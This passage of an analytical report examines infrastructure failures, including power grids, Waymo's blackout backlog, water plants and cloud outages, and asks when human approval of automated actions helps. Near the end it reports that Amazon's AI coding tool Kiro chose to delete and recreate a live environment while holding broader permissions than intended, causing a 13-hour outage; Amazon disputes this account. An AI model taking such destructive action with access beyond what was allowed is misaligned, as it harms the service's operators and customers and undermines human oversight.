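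E.ON opened the line in two steps, at 21:38 and 21:39. Warnings of high flows on other lines appeared almost at once. At 21:41, RWE told E.ON about the safety limit on a line joining their grids. The protection at RWE's end of that line was set lower than at E.ON's end, and E.ON's staff did not properly take this into account. Shortly after 22:00, the flow rose above the warning level, and at 22:08 RWE called E.ON to ask for urgent action.

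E.ON's operators decided to join two busbars, the heavy conductors that lines connect to in a substation. They expected this to reduce the current on the threatened line by about 80 amperes, but in the investigators' simulation it increased the current by 67 amperes. They did not calculate the effect or consult RWE because they thought there was no time. The line disconnected at 22:10:13, immediately after the switch closed. Within about 15 seconds the European grid had split into three parts.

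Automatic equipment then prevented a much larger blackout. The western part had almost 9,000 MW too little generation, and its frequency fell to about 49 Hz instead of the normal 50. Load-shedding relays cut off some 17,000 MW of demand, and more than 15 million households lost power, but the western grid did not collapse. The north-eastern part had too much generation, and disconnected wind farms added to the surplus when they came back automatically. Operators reconnected the three parts 38 minutes after the split.

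UCTE blamed E.ON's failure to satisfy the N-1 criterion and poor coordination between the operators. The first switching order was approved in advance, in that three companies had discussed it and none had objected, but none of them had checked the whole affected area for the new time. Leveson and colleagues would expect this mistake from reviewers who each see only part of a system. The second order was a hurried attempt to prevent a cascade, but it made the cascade start sooner. The operators had half an hour after the first warnings, which was enough time for a calculation, but they treated the problem as urgent only in the last few minutes.

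### The US Southwest, 8 September 2011

The blackout that cut off 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and northern Mexico began with a maintenance error at an Arizona substation, where a technician lost his place in a written switching procedure and missed a step. At 15:27:39 the high-voltage line from Hassayampa to North Gila disconnected, and power that had flowed along it to San Diego moved to smaller lines to the north and south.

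Two transformers in California's Coachella Valley overloaded and disconnected less than 40 seconds later. Their owner, the Imperial Irrigation District, had set their protection to disconnect them at about 127% of their normal rating, just above their emergency rating. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid, criticised this setting in their joint report (2012) because it gave operators too little time to respond. More equipment failed over the next ten minutes. At 15:38, an automatic scheme at the San Onofre nuclear plant separated San Diego from the grid to its north. San Diego did not have enough generation of its own and lost power within seconds.

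Operators had eleven minutes between the first failure and the last, enough time to take some actions but not to investigate much. They spent part of that time wrongly expecting the first line to return, because the utility that owned it had told others it could restore the line within minutes. The electrical angle between the line's two ends had grown too large to reconnect it safely, but the operators had no tool that showed this. Others saw the overloads in their own areas but didn't know what was happening in neighboring areas.

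The best opportunity to intervene came before the first line failed. Software at the Imperial Irrigation District had calculated that the loss of one Coachella Valley transformer would overload the other, but the operator was not watching that display. With advance warning, the district could have started local power stations to reduce the flow through the transformers. The investigators found that the region was not secure against the loss of a single line, and blamed weak planning as well as poor awareness in the control rooms. By continuing to operate the grid in that state, everyone had accepted the risk without making any decision that looked dangerous at the time.

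### Europe, 8 January 2021: a split that automatic action contained

The European grid split again in January 2021, with far less harm. At 14:04:25, protection equipment disconnected an overloaded link between two busbars at Ernestinovo, a substation in Croatia. Nearby lines took over the flow and failed in turn. After 43 seconds, the continental grid had separated into a north-western part with a shortfall of about 5,800 MW and a south-eastern part with a similar surplus.

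ENTSO-E's final report on the event (2021) credits automatic responses with steadying both parts. In France and Italy, automatic systems disconnected about 1,700 MW of demand from large industrial customers whose contracts allowed it. Grids in Scandinavia and Great Britain sent extra power over direct-current links. Frequency in the north-western part fell to about 49.74 Hz, well above the level at which relays start to cut off ordinary customers. Grid operators then coordinated the two parts by telephone and rejoined them about an hour later.

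People had arranged these responses beforehand, by signing contracts with the industrial customers and choosing the frequency at which each response would begin. No one could have done this within 43 seconds of the first failure. Human planning also contributed to the split, because the checks of what might fail next had left out the busbar link in Ernestinovo. The outcome was good partly because of how the grid divided, which left a power shortage about 65% as large as the one in 2006. If the shortage had been larger, the same kind of automatic action might not have spared ordinary customers.

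### Virginia, July 2024: many identical decisions at once

On the evening of 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand dropped off the grid in northern Virginia. A surge protector had failed on a 230 kV line. The line's equipment disconnected it and repeatedly tried to reconnect it, which is normal practice because many faults clear themselves. This fault persisted and caused six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds (NERC, 2025).

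The data centres' own power supplies, not the utility, disconnected them during voltage dips that the grid could tolerate. Many of the power supplies used the same logic, which switched a building to batteries and generators after three voltage disturbances within a minute and kept it there until somebody reconnected it manually. Each transfer sensibly protected one data centre's computers, but together the transfers removed as much demand from the grid as a large city uses. Nobody at the grid operator had known that the power supplies would act together.

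Losing demand raises both frequency and voltage. The frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz, from a normal 60 Hz, but the voltage rose enough that operators had to disconnect capacitors. This brought the voltage down, and no blackout followed. In this small case, operators managed the consequences of an automatic action that was too fast to review. Manual reconnection also helped, because 1,500 MW returning at once could have caused a second disturbance.

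NERC has since tried to get engineers to work out how a data centre will respond to a disturbance before it connects, and to include that response in their simulations. A task force has studied the risks of large loads, and in September 2025 NERC issued an alert recommending how to connect, test and operate them. Utilities had to report what they were doing, but the recommendations were not binding. Spain's generators raise the same issue on the supply side. When many owners choose similar settings for good local reasons, reviewing each owner's settings separately will not reveal their combined effect.

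### Comparing the cases

The table sets the time available after the first failure or switching action beside the chances people had earlier.

| Event | Time after the first failure or switching action | Earlier chance to prevent it | What people did | What automatic equipment did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 24 seconds until the lines to France disconnected | About two hours of unusual voltages | Damped oscillations but raised the voltage, then could not connect reactors in time | Disconnected generators; load shedding failed |
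| North America, 2003 | About an hour from the first of the three lines, then seven minutes | Trees, alarms and telephone warnings | Did not recognise the danger or shed load | Spread the cascade through relays, but saved some islands |
| Europe, 2006 | 32 minutes from the first switching order | Calculation before opening the line | Started the cascade and hastened it | Cut off 17,000 MW and prevented a wider collapse |
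| US Southwest, 2011 | 11 minutes | Software warning about the transformers | Started it by mistake and lacked a shared view | Disconnected equipment too soon for a response |
| Europe, 2021 | 43 seconds until the split | Including the busbar link in checks | Rejoined the grid an hour later | Caused the split, then contained it |
| Virginia, 2024 | 82 seconds of voltage dips | Asking how data centres would respond | Lowered the voltage and managed reconnection | Removed 1,500 MW of demand |

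The time available explains only some of the differences. Ohio's operators had the longest and did the least, while E.ON's operators needed a calculation more than extra minutes to make a better decision. More time helps only when operators know what is happening and have an effective remedy. The 2021 response was fast, but speed alone would not have helped the Spanish load-shedding scheme, which applied a remedy for the wrong problem.

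The strongest evidence against relying on human review is that no operator in these cases stopped a cascade once it was spreading within seconds. The evidence for keeping people involved comes mostly from earlier decisions that operators could have made differently, such as whether to cut demand in Ohio or check E.ON's switching plan. This evidence is less certain because it relies on simulations and hindsight to judge what would have happened.

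### Why the record under-counts successful operators

Investigators usually write about failures. An operator who notices a rising load and adjusts two power stations in time to prevent a failure leaves only a line in a control-room log, while a missed warning may lead to a report of several hundred pages. Suppose operators stop 990 of 1,000 dangerous disturbances, and investigators find an operator's mistake in eight of the ten that become blackouts. Someone who read only the investigators' reports would see mistakes in 80% of cases, even though the operators had succeeded 99% of the time.

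The rules for opening an investigation build in this bias. ENTSO-E's expert panels have to investigate an incident only if it is in one of the two most serious classes. The thresholds for smaller violations can also exclude brief dangers. In Spain, the voltage exceeded 110% of nominal for 16 seconds, but European rules count a high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, according to the extract from the panel's report in gruizlegal's *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). The oscillations that morning also violated no criterion. If the operators' response to them had worked without side effects, few people outside the control rooms would have heard of it.

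Relays clear ordinary short circuits every day without anyone writing a report, so the mistakes of automatic equipment also receive more attention than its successes. We therefore cannot determine from the blackout record whether people or software fail more often without knowing how many dangerous situations each faced, including those that ended well. Investigations of contained events help a little, but they may favour automation, because a relay's action leaves an exact electrical record, while an operator's good judgement often looks like routine work.

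EPRI also warns that, in hindsight, investigators may see a predictable sequence where the people involved saw scattered signs, much as Perrow argued about Three Mile Island. The investigators' own interests matter too. The ENTSO-E panel drew its members from grid operators, regional coordination centres and regulators, and included an expert from Red Eléctrica, though people from unaffected operators led it. EPRI's clients were on the other side of the dispute.

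According to passages quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026), several plant owners in Spain had no recordings to show why their generators disconnected, and some clocks were not synchronised well enough to establish the order of events. The investigating panel proposed common rules for sharing data and a routine check after every unexpected generator trip, including those that cause no further trouble. Such checks would reveal faulty settings sooner and provide a better count of small failures. To count the cascades that people prevent, control rooms would also have to record why an operator intervened and estimate what would have happened otherwise.

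## Water and traffic failures that began with a loss of power

Water plants, traffic signals and gas wells need electricity, so a power cut can start failures far outside the grid. The people who might contain those failures work for other organisations and often learn of the power cut only from its effects. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 also overwhelmed a human approval step that a robotaxi company had added for safety.

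### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) customers, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, was running driverless taxis there. Its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop and usually drives on without help, but it sometimes sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that the car can safely proceed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reports that the assistant sends back advice, which the car typically follows, rather than steering the car. The car waits until the answer arrives.

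Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But the cars' requests for confirmation rose so sharply that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. The times below come from Waymo's more detailed filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services (Waymo, 2026); the city's response, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026); and Smart Cities Dive.

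| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 pm | PG&E's outage begins, reaching its peak about two hours later |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arriving at the burning substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Emergency dispatchers start calling Waymo's hotline for first responders |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation climb well above their usual level |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
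| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of trouble with driverless cars than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that Waymo logged as needing outside help, or nearly two per car. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In at least 63 cases somebody had to retrieve the car, according to a hearing summary from the county transportation authority, SFCTA. The same summary incorrectly states that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which is the number of stops, not cars.

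These figures do not give a failure rate for the approval step. Some of the stops happened in ordinary traffic jams, and a two-minute stop counts the same as a 50-minute one. Waymo at first withheld the number of stops as confidential, and at a city hearing in March 2026 it declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. SFMTA thinks the true number was much higher because its staff had more urgent work than filling in reports, but it says it cannot easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. The clearest harm was to emergency services. Besides the delayed ambulance, a Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, although the city had already sent the company two electronic messages to keep its cars out of the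 area.

The blocked firefighters and the dispatchers' calls show that the cars were causing some trouble well before 5 pm, although Waymo says they had no notable difficulty in the first hours. A few early blockages are compatible with a later surge, but they were also a warning that Waymo could have acted on.

### How a safe check became a bottleneck

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, and says they worked well in smaller outages. When one car reaches one dark signal, waiting a few seconds for an assistant to confirm does little harm and may prevent a collision. But all the cars share the same assistants. Waymo has about 70, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts the fleet at more than 2,500 cars across all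 its cities. If all the assistants were working at once, there would be about 36 cars for each, but Waymo has not disclosed the actual ratio.

A small team can serve a large fleet as long as the cars need help at different times. Suppose each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of sending a request in any minute, independently of the others. The team receives an average of eight requests a minute, and more than 20 in a minute only about once a week, so a company could reasonably staff for 20. If a blackout then raises each car's chance to 10%, the team receives about 80 requests a minute until the lights come back. Testing one car at a time would never reveal this problem, because each car is behaving as designed.

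When requests outnumber reviewers, a queue builds up, and what happens to most cars then depends on what they do while they wait. Waymo's cars stayed where they were, sometimes in the middle of a junction. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some robotaxis in pictures from that day were blocking others. Answering requests in the order they arrive would be inefficient in such a jam, because a car with permission to go may be stuck behind one that is still waiting. Somebody has to free the cars in the right order, as when queues form a closed loop around a city block.

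The overload then passed from one group of people to the next, much as it passes between components in a cascading failure. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One waited 53 minutes. Firefighters and other first responders moved some of the cars themselves, which took them away from emergencies when the fire department was receiving 58% more calls than usual. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive.

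The hotline had already failed once, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor. As with Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island, an earlier incident had exposed the weakness, but nobody corrected it in time.

Before Waymo gave its explanation, several experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Smith speculated that the cars' software had rejected the assistants' advice, or that Waymo had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo's account of a backlog, which rests on the company's own records, makes a lost connection less likely as the main cause. It does not rule out poor sorting, which could have made the delays longer than a staff shortage alone would have.

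Elon Musk said the outage had not affected Tesla's robotaxis. Tesla's cars in San Francisco had human drivers on board, so each car had its own reviewer and no queue for review could form. This arrangement requires one employee per car.

### What Waymo changed and how critics replied

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce human review in the conditions where that review had failed. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have enough information to cross dark signals with fewer requests for review. A new internal alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training and introduced a way to handle the most urgent problems first. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, the company says it can increase remote assistance to match demand, but members of the city's Board of Supervisors were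 sceptical.

Marking a region replaces many decisions about single junctions with one decision about all of them. This uses scarce attention better, because the relevant fact, that the power is out, is the same at every junction. However, a wrongly marked region would give every car inside it false information. The 7,000 successful crossings are also limited evidence that the cars can safely do without the check, because Waymo does not separate crossings that an assistant confirmed from those the software handled alone.

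Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to be at fault. He called the incident an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had problems. The surge in requests began nearly four hours after PG&E's outage started, and Waymo suspended service 55 minutes later. At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives said they had wanted riders to reach their destinations, and that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

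Koopman is probably right that an earlier suspension would have helped, but reports of trouble peaked after Waymo had suspended service. Cars already on the street still had to find somewhere to park or return to a depot, often past the same dark signals. A supervisor's power to stop a fleet is much less useful if the cars cannot stop safely where they are.

Even after Waymo's explanation, Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that the company could cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called for federal rules on remote operations, including backup capacity for catastrophic failures. More remote assistants or fewer requests would shorten the queue. But if an earthquake also took down the mobile network, extra assistants would not help, and only cars that could decide without them would keep moving.

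State regulators have since made several decisions about Waymo, but none of those described here establishes why its cars stopped. In August 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission approved an expansion of the service. San Diego's transit agency had cited the outage in a protest, but the staff ruled the protest outside the scope of their review, according to their *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). They also asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions and accepted its answer as responsive.

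In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules requiring autonomous vehicle companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* shows that the department first published a draft for comment in April 2025, so the rulemaking was not a response to the blackout. In November 2026, the department ordered Waymo to stop driving on California freeways. The company linked the order to encounters with construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

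Waymo cars were involved in gridlock again during the city's celebrations on 4 July 2026, and Lurie asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). The holiday gridlock did not test the remedy for blackouts, but it suggests that giving the cars information about one type of citywide disruption leaves other types unaddressed.

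### Richmond, Virginia, January 2025

The human step failed in San Francisco because too many requests reached it, whereas in Richmond the people who had to take over from a failed automatic step did not have enough time.

The city's water treatment plant could draw power from two supply lines. In winter, it ran on one and relied on automatic switchgear to transfer it to the other if the first failed. Early on 6 January 2025, during a snowstorm, the first supply failed and the automatic transfer did not work. HNTB, the engineering firm the city hired to investigate, traced the crisis to this failure and the flooding that followed.

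The plant flooded because the power cut stopped the pumps that sent treated water out, while valves that let filtered water in stayed open. Water kept flowing by gravity into the storage basins, which overflowed into the lower levels of the plant and submerged pumps and electrical equipment. Staff switched the plant to the second supply by hand, but the submerged equipment could not be restarted. Much of the city lost water pressure, and residents had to boil their water until 11 January. Neighbouring counties that bought water from Richmond also had shortages.

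After the automatic transfer failed, staff had to recognise the failure, switch the power supply by hand and close the valves before the basins overflowed. Valves that closed automatically when the power failed would have given staff more time to restore power, provided the valves closed slowly enough to avoid water hammer.

The most useful human decision would have been to run the plant on both power supplies at once before the storm, as it ran in summer, which would have made it less dependent on the transfer. The Virginia Department of Health called the crisis avoidable. The case is not good evidence for or against requiring human approval of automated decisions, because no one was there to approve or reject the transfer. It does show that a manual backup needs enough time to work, and that operators may not find out how much time they have until the automatic system fails.

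### Texas, February 2021

In Texas, power cuts meant to save the grid also reduced its fuel supply. Extreme cold froze equipment at power stations and gas wells just as people turned up their heating. Shortly after 1 am on 15 February, the grid operator ERCOT began ordering utilities to cut power to customers. The grid's frequency still fell below 59.4 Hz, a level at which power stations could disconnect automatically after nine minutes. It stayed below that level for a little over four minutes before further cuts raised it.

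In this case, operators stopped a cascade with minutes to spare. The frequency had fallen almost to 59.3 Hz, the level at which relays would have started to shed load automatically. The operators knew that cutting load would work, and they could do it without first finding out why each power station had failed. At the worst point they had ordered cuts of 20,000 MW, the largest controlled load shedding in American history, according to a joint report by federal regulators and NERC (2021). More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for days.

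Utilities chose which circuits to disconnect and tried to spare those serving critical customers such as hospitals. Most of the gas production and processing facilities investigators surveyed had no such protection. When these facilities lost power, wells and processing equipment stopped, and less gas reached the power stations.

This loop increases the amount of demand that operators must cut. Suppose that cutting 1,000 MW of demand also stops enough gas production to shut down 200 MW of generation. Operators must then cut another 200 MW, which shuts down a further 40 MW of generation, and so on, until they have cut 1,250 MW. If the utilities had kept the gas facilities powered, the first cut would have been enough.

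The loop made the Texas crisis worse but did not start it, since gas production had begun to fall before the power cuts. The investigators attributed about 43% of the decline to freezing weather and about 21% to a loss of power, which includes damage to power lines as well as deliberate cuts.

Some water treatment plants and pumping stations also lost power, while burst pipes and taps people had left dripping drained the mains. Pressure fell, and more than 14 million people had their water service disrupted or had to boil their water.

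Asking a person to approve each cut would not have stopped the loop. An operator with four minutes left cannot work out which circuits power the gas wells that supply power stations. Utilities needed that information on their lists beforehand, and gas companies were best placed to supply it. Texas passed a law in 2021 that requires regulators to identify critical gas facilities, so that utilities know which circuits to spare.

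### Traffic signals with and without an engineer's approval

Cities also use software to set traffic signals on ordinary days. Some systems recommend timings for engineers to approve, while others change the signals directly.

Google's Green Light is of the first kind. It uses driving data from Google Maps to model traffic at a junction, then recommends a change, such as giving one direction a few more seconds of green or coordinating two neighbouring junctions. City engineers accept or reject the recommendation, and Google says they can implement it in as little as five minutes with their existing equipment. In 2023, Green Light was in use at 70 junctions in 12 cities. Google's own early estimates suggested up to 30% fewer stops and up to 10% lower emissions at junctions.

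Green Light's timings can wait for approval with little loss because they can stay in place for weeks. Adaptive signal control recalculates timings within seconds or minutes as traffic changes, so engineers can only set limits, monitor the system and adjust it later. Some adaptive systems make only small changes. SCOOT, which British engineers developed, typically changes the length of a green light by only a few seconds at a time, so one bad calculation does little harm before the next calculation, as with the small moves in RAND's simulation.

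Stephen Smith and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2013) tested an adaptive signal system called Surtrac at nine junctions in Pittsburgh. Travel times fell by about 25% and waiting times by about 40% compared with the previous signal timings. In Hangzhou, China, Alibaba used its City Brain system to control signals at 104 junctions in one district, and reported that traffic moved 15% faster. Hangzhou also fell sharply in a national ranking of congested cities, but the city was expanding its metro and restricting car registrations in those years, so City Brain may explain only part of that drop.

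Neither kind of system should be able to make the worst mistake, which is giving a green light to two conflicting streams of traffic. In the United States, a separate device in the roadside cabinet checks the lights. If it detects a conflict, it switches the junction to flashing signals within a second, without needing approval. Engineers can add automatic checks for timings that are legal but would cause gridlock.

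We can't tell from these results whether an engineer's approval prevents such mistakes. The evaluations measure stops, speed and travel time, not how often the software chose harmful timings, and each compares its system with a different set of old timings. None compares failure rates with and without approval. To make that comparison, a city would have to run the same software at similar junctions, require approval at only some of them, and include days when an accident or a power cut disrupted traffic.

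## Cloud outages and surveys of change approval

Software companies have come closer than cities to measuring the effect of approval, because they make thousands of changes a year and can count how many fail. Their services are also infrastructure, since airlines, hospitals and shops run on computers rented from a few cloud providers, and those providers rely on one another. When Google Cloud failed in June 2025, so did some services of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A provider's automation can send a change around the world within seconds, leaving no time to review it as it spreads.

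Three large failures are unusually well documented because the companies responsible published detailed explanations. These accounts are self-reported, but the companies do admit to specific mistakes.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs so deep inside Windows that an error in it can crash the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent its customers a small file of rules for recognising new kinds of attack. More than 8 million Windows machines crashed and kept restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The crashes affected airlines, banks and healthcare services, among others.

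CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a version of Falcon released in February, almost five months before the crash. That version defined a new type of rule with 21 fields, but the code supplied values for only 20. This did no harm as long as a rule accepted anything in the 21st field, because Falcon then never looked for a value there. The rules used in every test and the first four sent to customers were all of this kind. One of the two new rules in July specified what the 21st field had to contain, so Falcon tried to read a value that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

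A reviewer who checked the July file against the definition would have found nothing wrong. An automatic validator made the same comparison and passed the file, because it was also written for 21 values. To find the fault, someone would have had to compare the definition with the code in February. Software is better suited to that check than a reviewer is, and CrowdStrike now uses software to count the fields every time it builds Falcon.

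A staged rollout would almost certainly have contained the damage, because the faulty rule crashed machines soon after they received it. CrowdStrike already released Falcon's code in stages, beginning with its own computers, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), rule files skipped those stages so that the company could respond quickly to new attacks. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these files in stages too, and customers can decide when to receive them.

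CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. That protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others were crashing too early to download a correction. Somebody had to start each of those in a special mode and delete the file. CrowdStrike acknowledged in *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) that customers and partners did much of this work alongside its staff. About 99% of the machines were back online by 29 July.

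### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google's failure also began when new data triggered a fault in code that was already running in production. A program called Service Control checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May 2025, Google added a feature to it and released the new code region by region. Nothing went wrong during the rollout, because the new code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one.

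The policy change was made on 12 June, at about 10:45 am Pacific time, and some of its fields were accidentally left blank. Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle a blank field, so Service Control crashed worldwide, restarted, read the same data and crashed again. Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), does not identify who or what made the change. In an earlier statement, preserved in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), Google called the change an "invalid automated quota update".

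A reviewer would have had a better chance of catching this error than the one at CrowdStrike, because blank fields are visible. But the reviewer would have had to know that the blanks were a mistake, and a program can reject blank fields more reliably than a person can spot them. Releasing the policy change in stages would have limited the crash to the first region. Google had released the code in stages, but this gave false reassurance because the part that failed was never tested during the rollout.

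Google's engineers repaired the failure quickly, partly because the new feature came with a "red button" that could switch it off. They began investigating within two minutes, found the cause within ten and had switched the feature off everywhere within 40. In the largest regions, however, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all needed to read. A random delay before each copy's request would have spread out the load. With 10,000 copies making one request each, for example, random delays of up to 100 seconds reduce the load from 10,000 requests in one second to about 100 a second. Google had not built in such a delay, so engineers had to limit the restarts themselves, and recovery in one region took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

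The outage also disabled the page where Google reports outages, so the first public notice came about an hour late. Some customers lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

The AWS failure involved no new release to approve. DynamoDB is a database service on which many other AWS services depend. To reach it, a program looks up its address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the automation that keeps this address up to date. One program, the Planner, regularly produces a new plan listing which machines should receive traffic. Three identical programs, the Enactors, independently put the plans into effect, so that the service can survive the loss of any one.

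On the night of 19 October 2025, two Enactors interfered with each other in northern Virginia:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The second Enactor applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones.
3. The first Enactor finally applied its plan, which was now out of date, over the newer one.
4. The second Enactor deleted that plan because it was old, although it was now in use.

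DynamoDB's address record was now empty, and the inconsistency stopped every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the automation.

A person asked to approve each plan would have had no reason to object, because both plans were valid when the Planner produced them. Approval could have made this fault more likely. The first Enactor's check was wrong by the time it acted, and a pause for approval between the check and the action would have lengthened the gap. The Enactor has to repeat the check at the moment it makes the change. A staged rollout would not have helped either, because this automation had been running normally and the fault depended on unlucky timing.

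Dividing the service into regions contained much of the damage, as Perrow's argument for modules would predict. But some customers in every AWS region could not run queries in Redshift, another database service, because it relied on a login system in Virginia.

Restoring the address took two hours and 37 minutes, but by then the failure had spread to other services. The whole disruption lasted more than 14 hours.

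| Pacific time | What was failing | What engineers did |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 pm to 2:25 am | DynamoDB's address | Restored the record |
| 2:25 to 5:28 am | The system that manages physical servers | Limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system |
| 6:21 to 10:36 am | Network settings for new virtual machines | Reduced the load until the backlog cleared |
| 5:30 am to 2:09 pm | Health checks that removed working equipment from service | Turned off the automatic removal at 9:36 am |

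The second failure resembled Waymo's backlog in San Francisco. The system has to regularly renew its connection to every physical server, and these connections expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew them all, but the work took so long that renewals timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so its engineers tried several remedies until one worked. High reliability theorists would expect people to be most valuable in this kind of emergency.

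In the last row of the table, automation was causing harm. New machines failed their health checks because their network settings had not arrived, and the system responded by removing working capacity. Engineers stopped it, and the connection errors ended. Human supervision clearly succeeded here, though the intervention came almost three hours after monitoring had detected the problem. AWS later turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix them, and said it would limit how much capacity the health checks could remove.

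### How staged rollout and automatic rollback work

In a staged rollout, a company might send a change to 1% of its machines, then 10%, 50% and all of them, waiting an hour between stages. Software compares the failure rate of the updated machines with that of the others. If the updated machines' rate is higher by more than a set margin, the software restores the previous version without waiting for a person (automatic rollback). A fault detected in the first hour reaches only 1% of the machines, but an urgent security fix takes three hours to reach the last of them. CrowdStrike sent its rule files to everyone at once to avoid that delay.

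The first stage has to be large enough to reveal the fault. The CrowdStrike fault would have shown up on a handful of machines. If a fault crashes only one machine in 1,000, a stage of 100 machines has about a 10% chance of producing at least one crash, while a stage of 3,000 has about a 95% chance. A stage of any size will miss the fault if the faulty code never runs during the rollout, as happened at Google. Google now plans to put new features in critical programs behind switches that are off by default, so that it can both install and turn on each feature gradually.

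Rollback also requires machines that can still receive instructions. In February 2026, a configuration change disrupted a safety filter used by Google's Gemini AI models. According to Google Cloud (2026), engineers received an automatic alert 17 minutes later, restored the old configuration and added capacity. The service recovered within two hours. CrowdStrike withdrew its file in less than two hours, but recovery took days because the crashed computers could not receive instructions.

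### The dispute over Amazon's outages

AI tools now write and carry out some software changes. Amazon has become the main public test case for whether such changes need more human review, but the company and the Financial Times disagree about what happened there.

The first dispute concerned an AWS failure in December 2025. The newspaper reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, change a system that helps customers track their costs. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the service was interrupted for 13 hours. Amazon replied in February 2026 that someone had caused the failure by setting access permissions incorrectly, which could have happened with any tool. It said the failure affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries.

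Both accounts can be true. According to Briefly's news digest *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but it had the permissions of the engineer using it, and these were broader than intended. If so, the approval rule existed but nothing enforced it. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to its live systems.

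The second dispute began in March 2026, after Amazon's shopping site failed for nearly six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted an internal briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" in which "Gen-AI assisted changes" were one factor. The article also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. Amazon already had ordinary code review, and The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* pointed out that the new element was a separate requirement for AI-assisted work.

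Amazon denied this. It said that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI, and said the newspaper had corrected some of its initial claims.

Other reporting supports parts of the newspaper's account. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays the Financial Times' finding that someone deleted the reference to AI from the briefing document before the meeting. It also cites internal documents, obtained by CNBC, in which senior vice president Dave Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. According to NDTV, Business Insider reported a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335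 critical systems, which would require engineers to get two reviews and document each change before releasing it.

The reset may explain how Amazon could deny that it had made a new rule for AI users while its engineers faced more review, because a rule covering every change to a critical system also covers AI-assisted changes. The cause of the outages is still disputed. None of these accounts compares failure rates before and after the extra review, so they don't show whether it worked.

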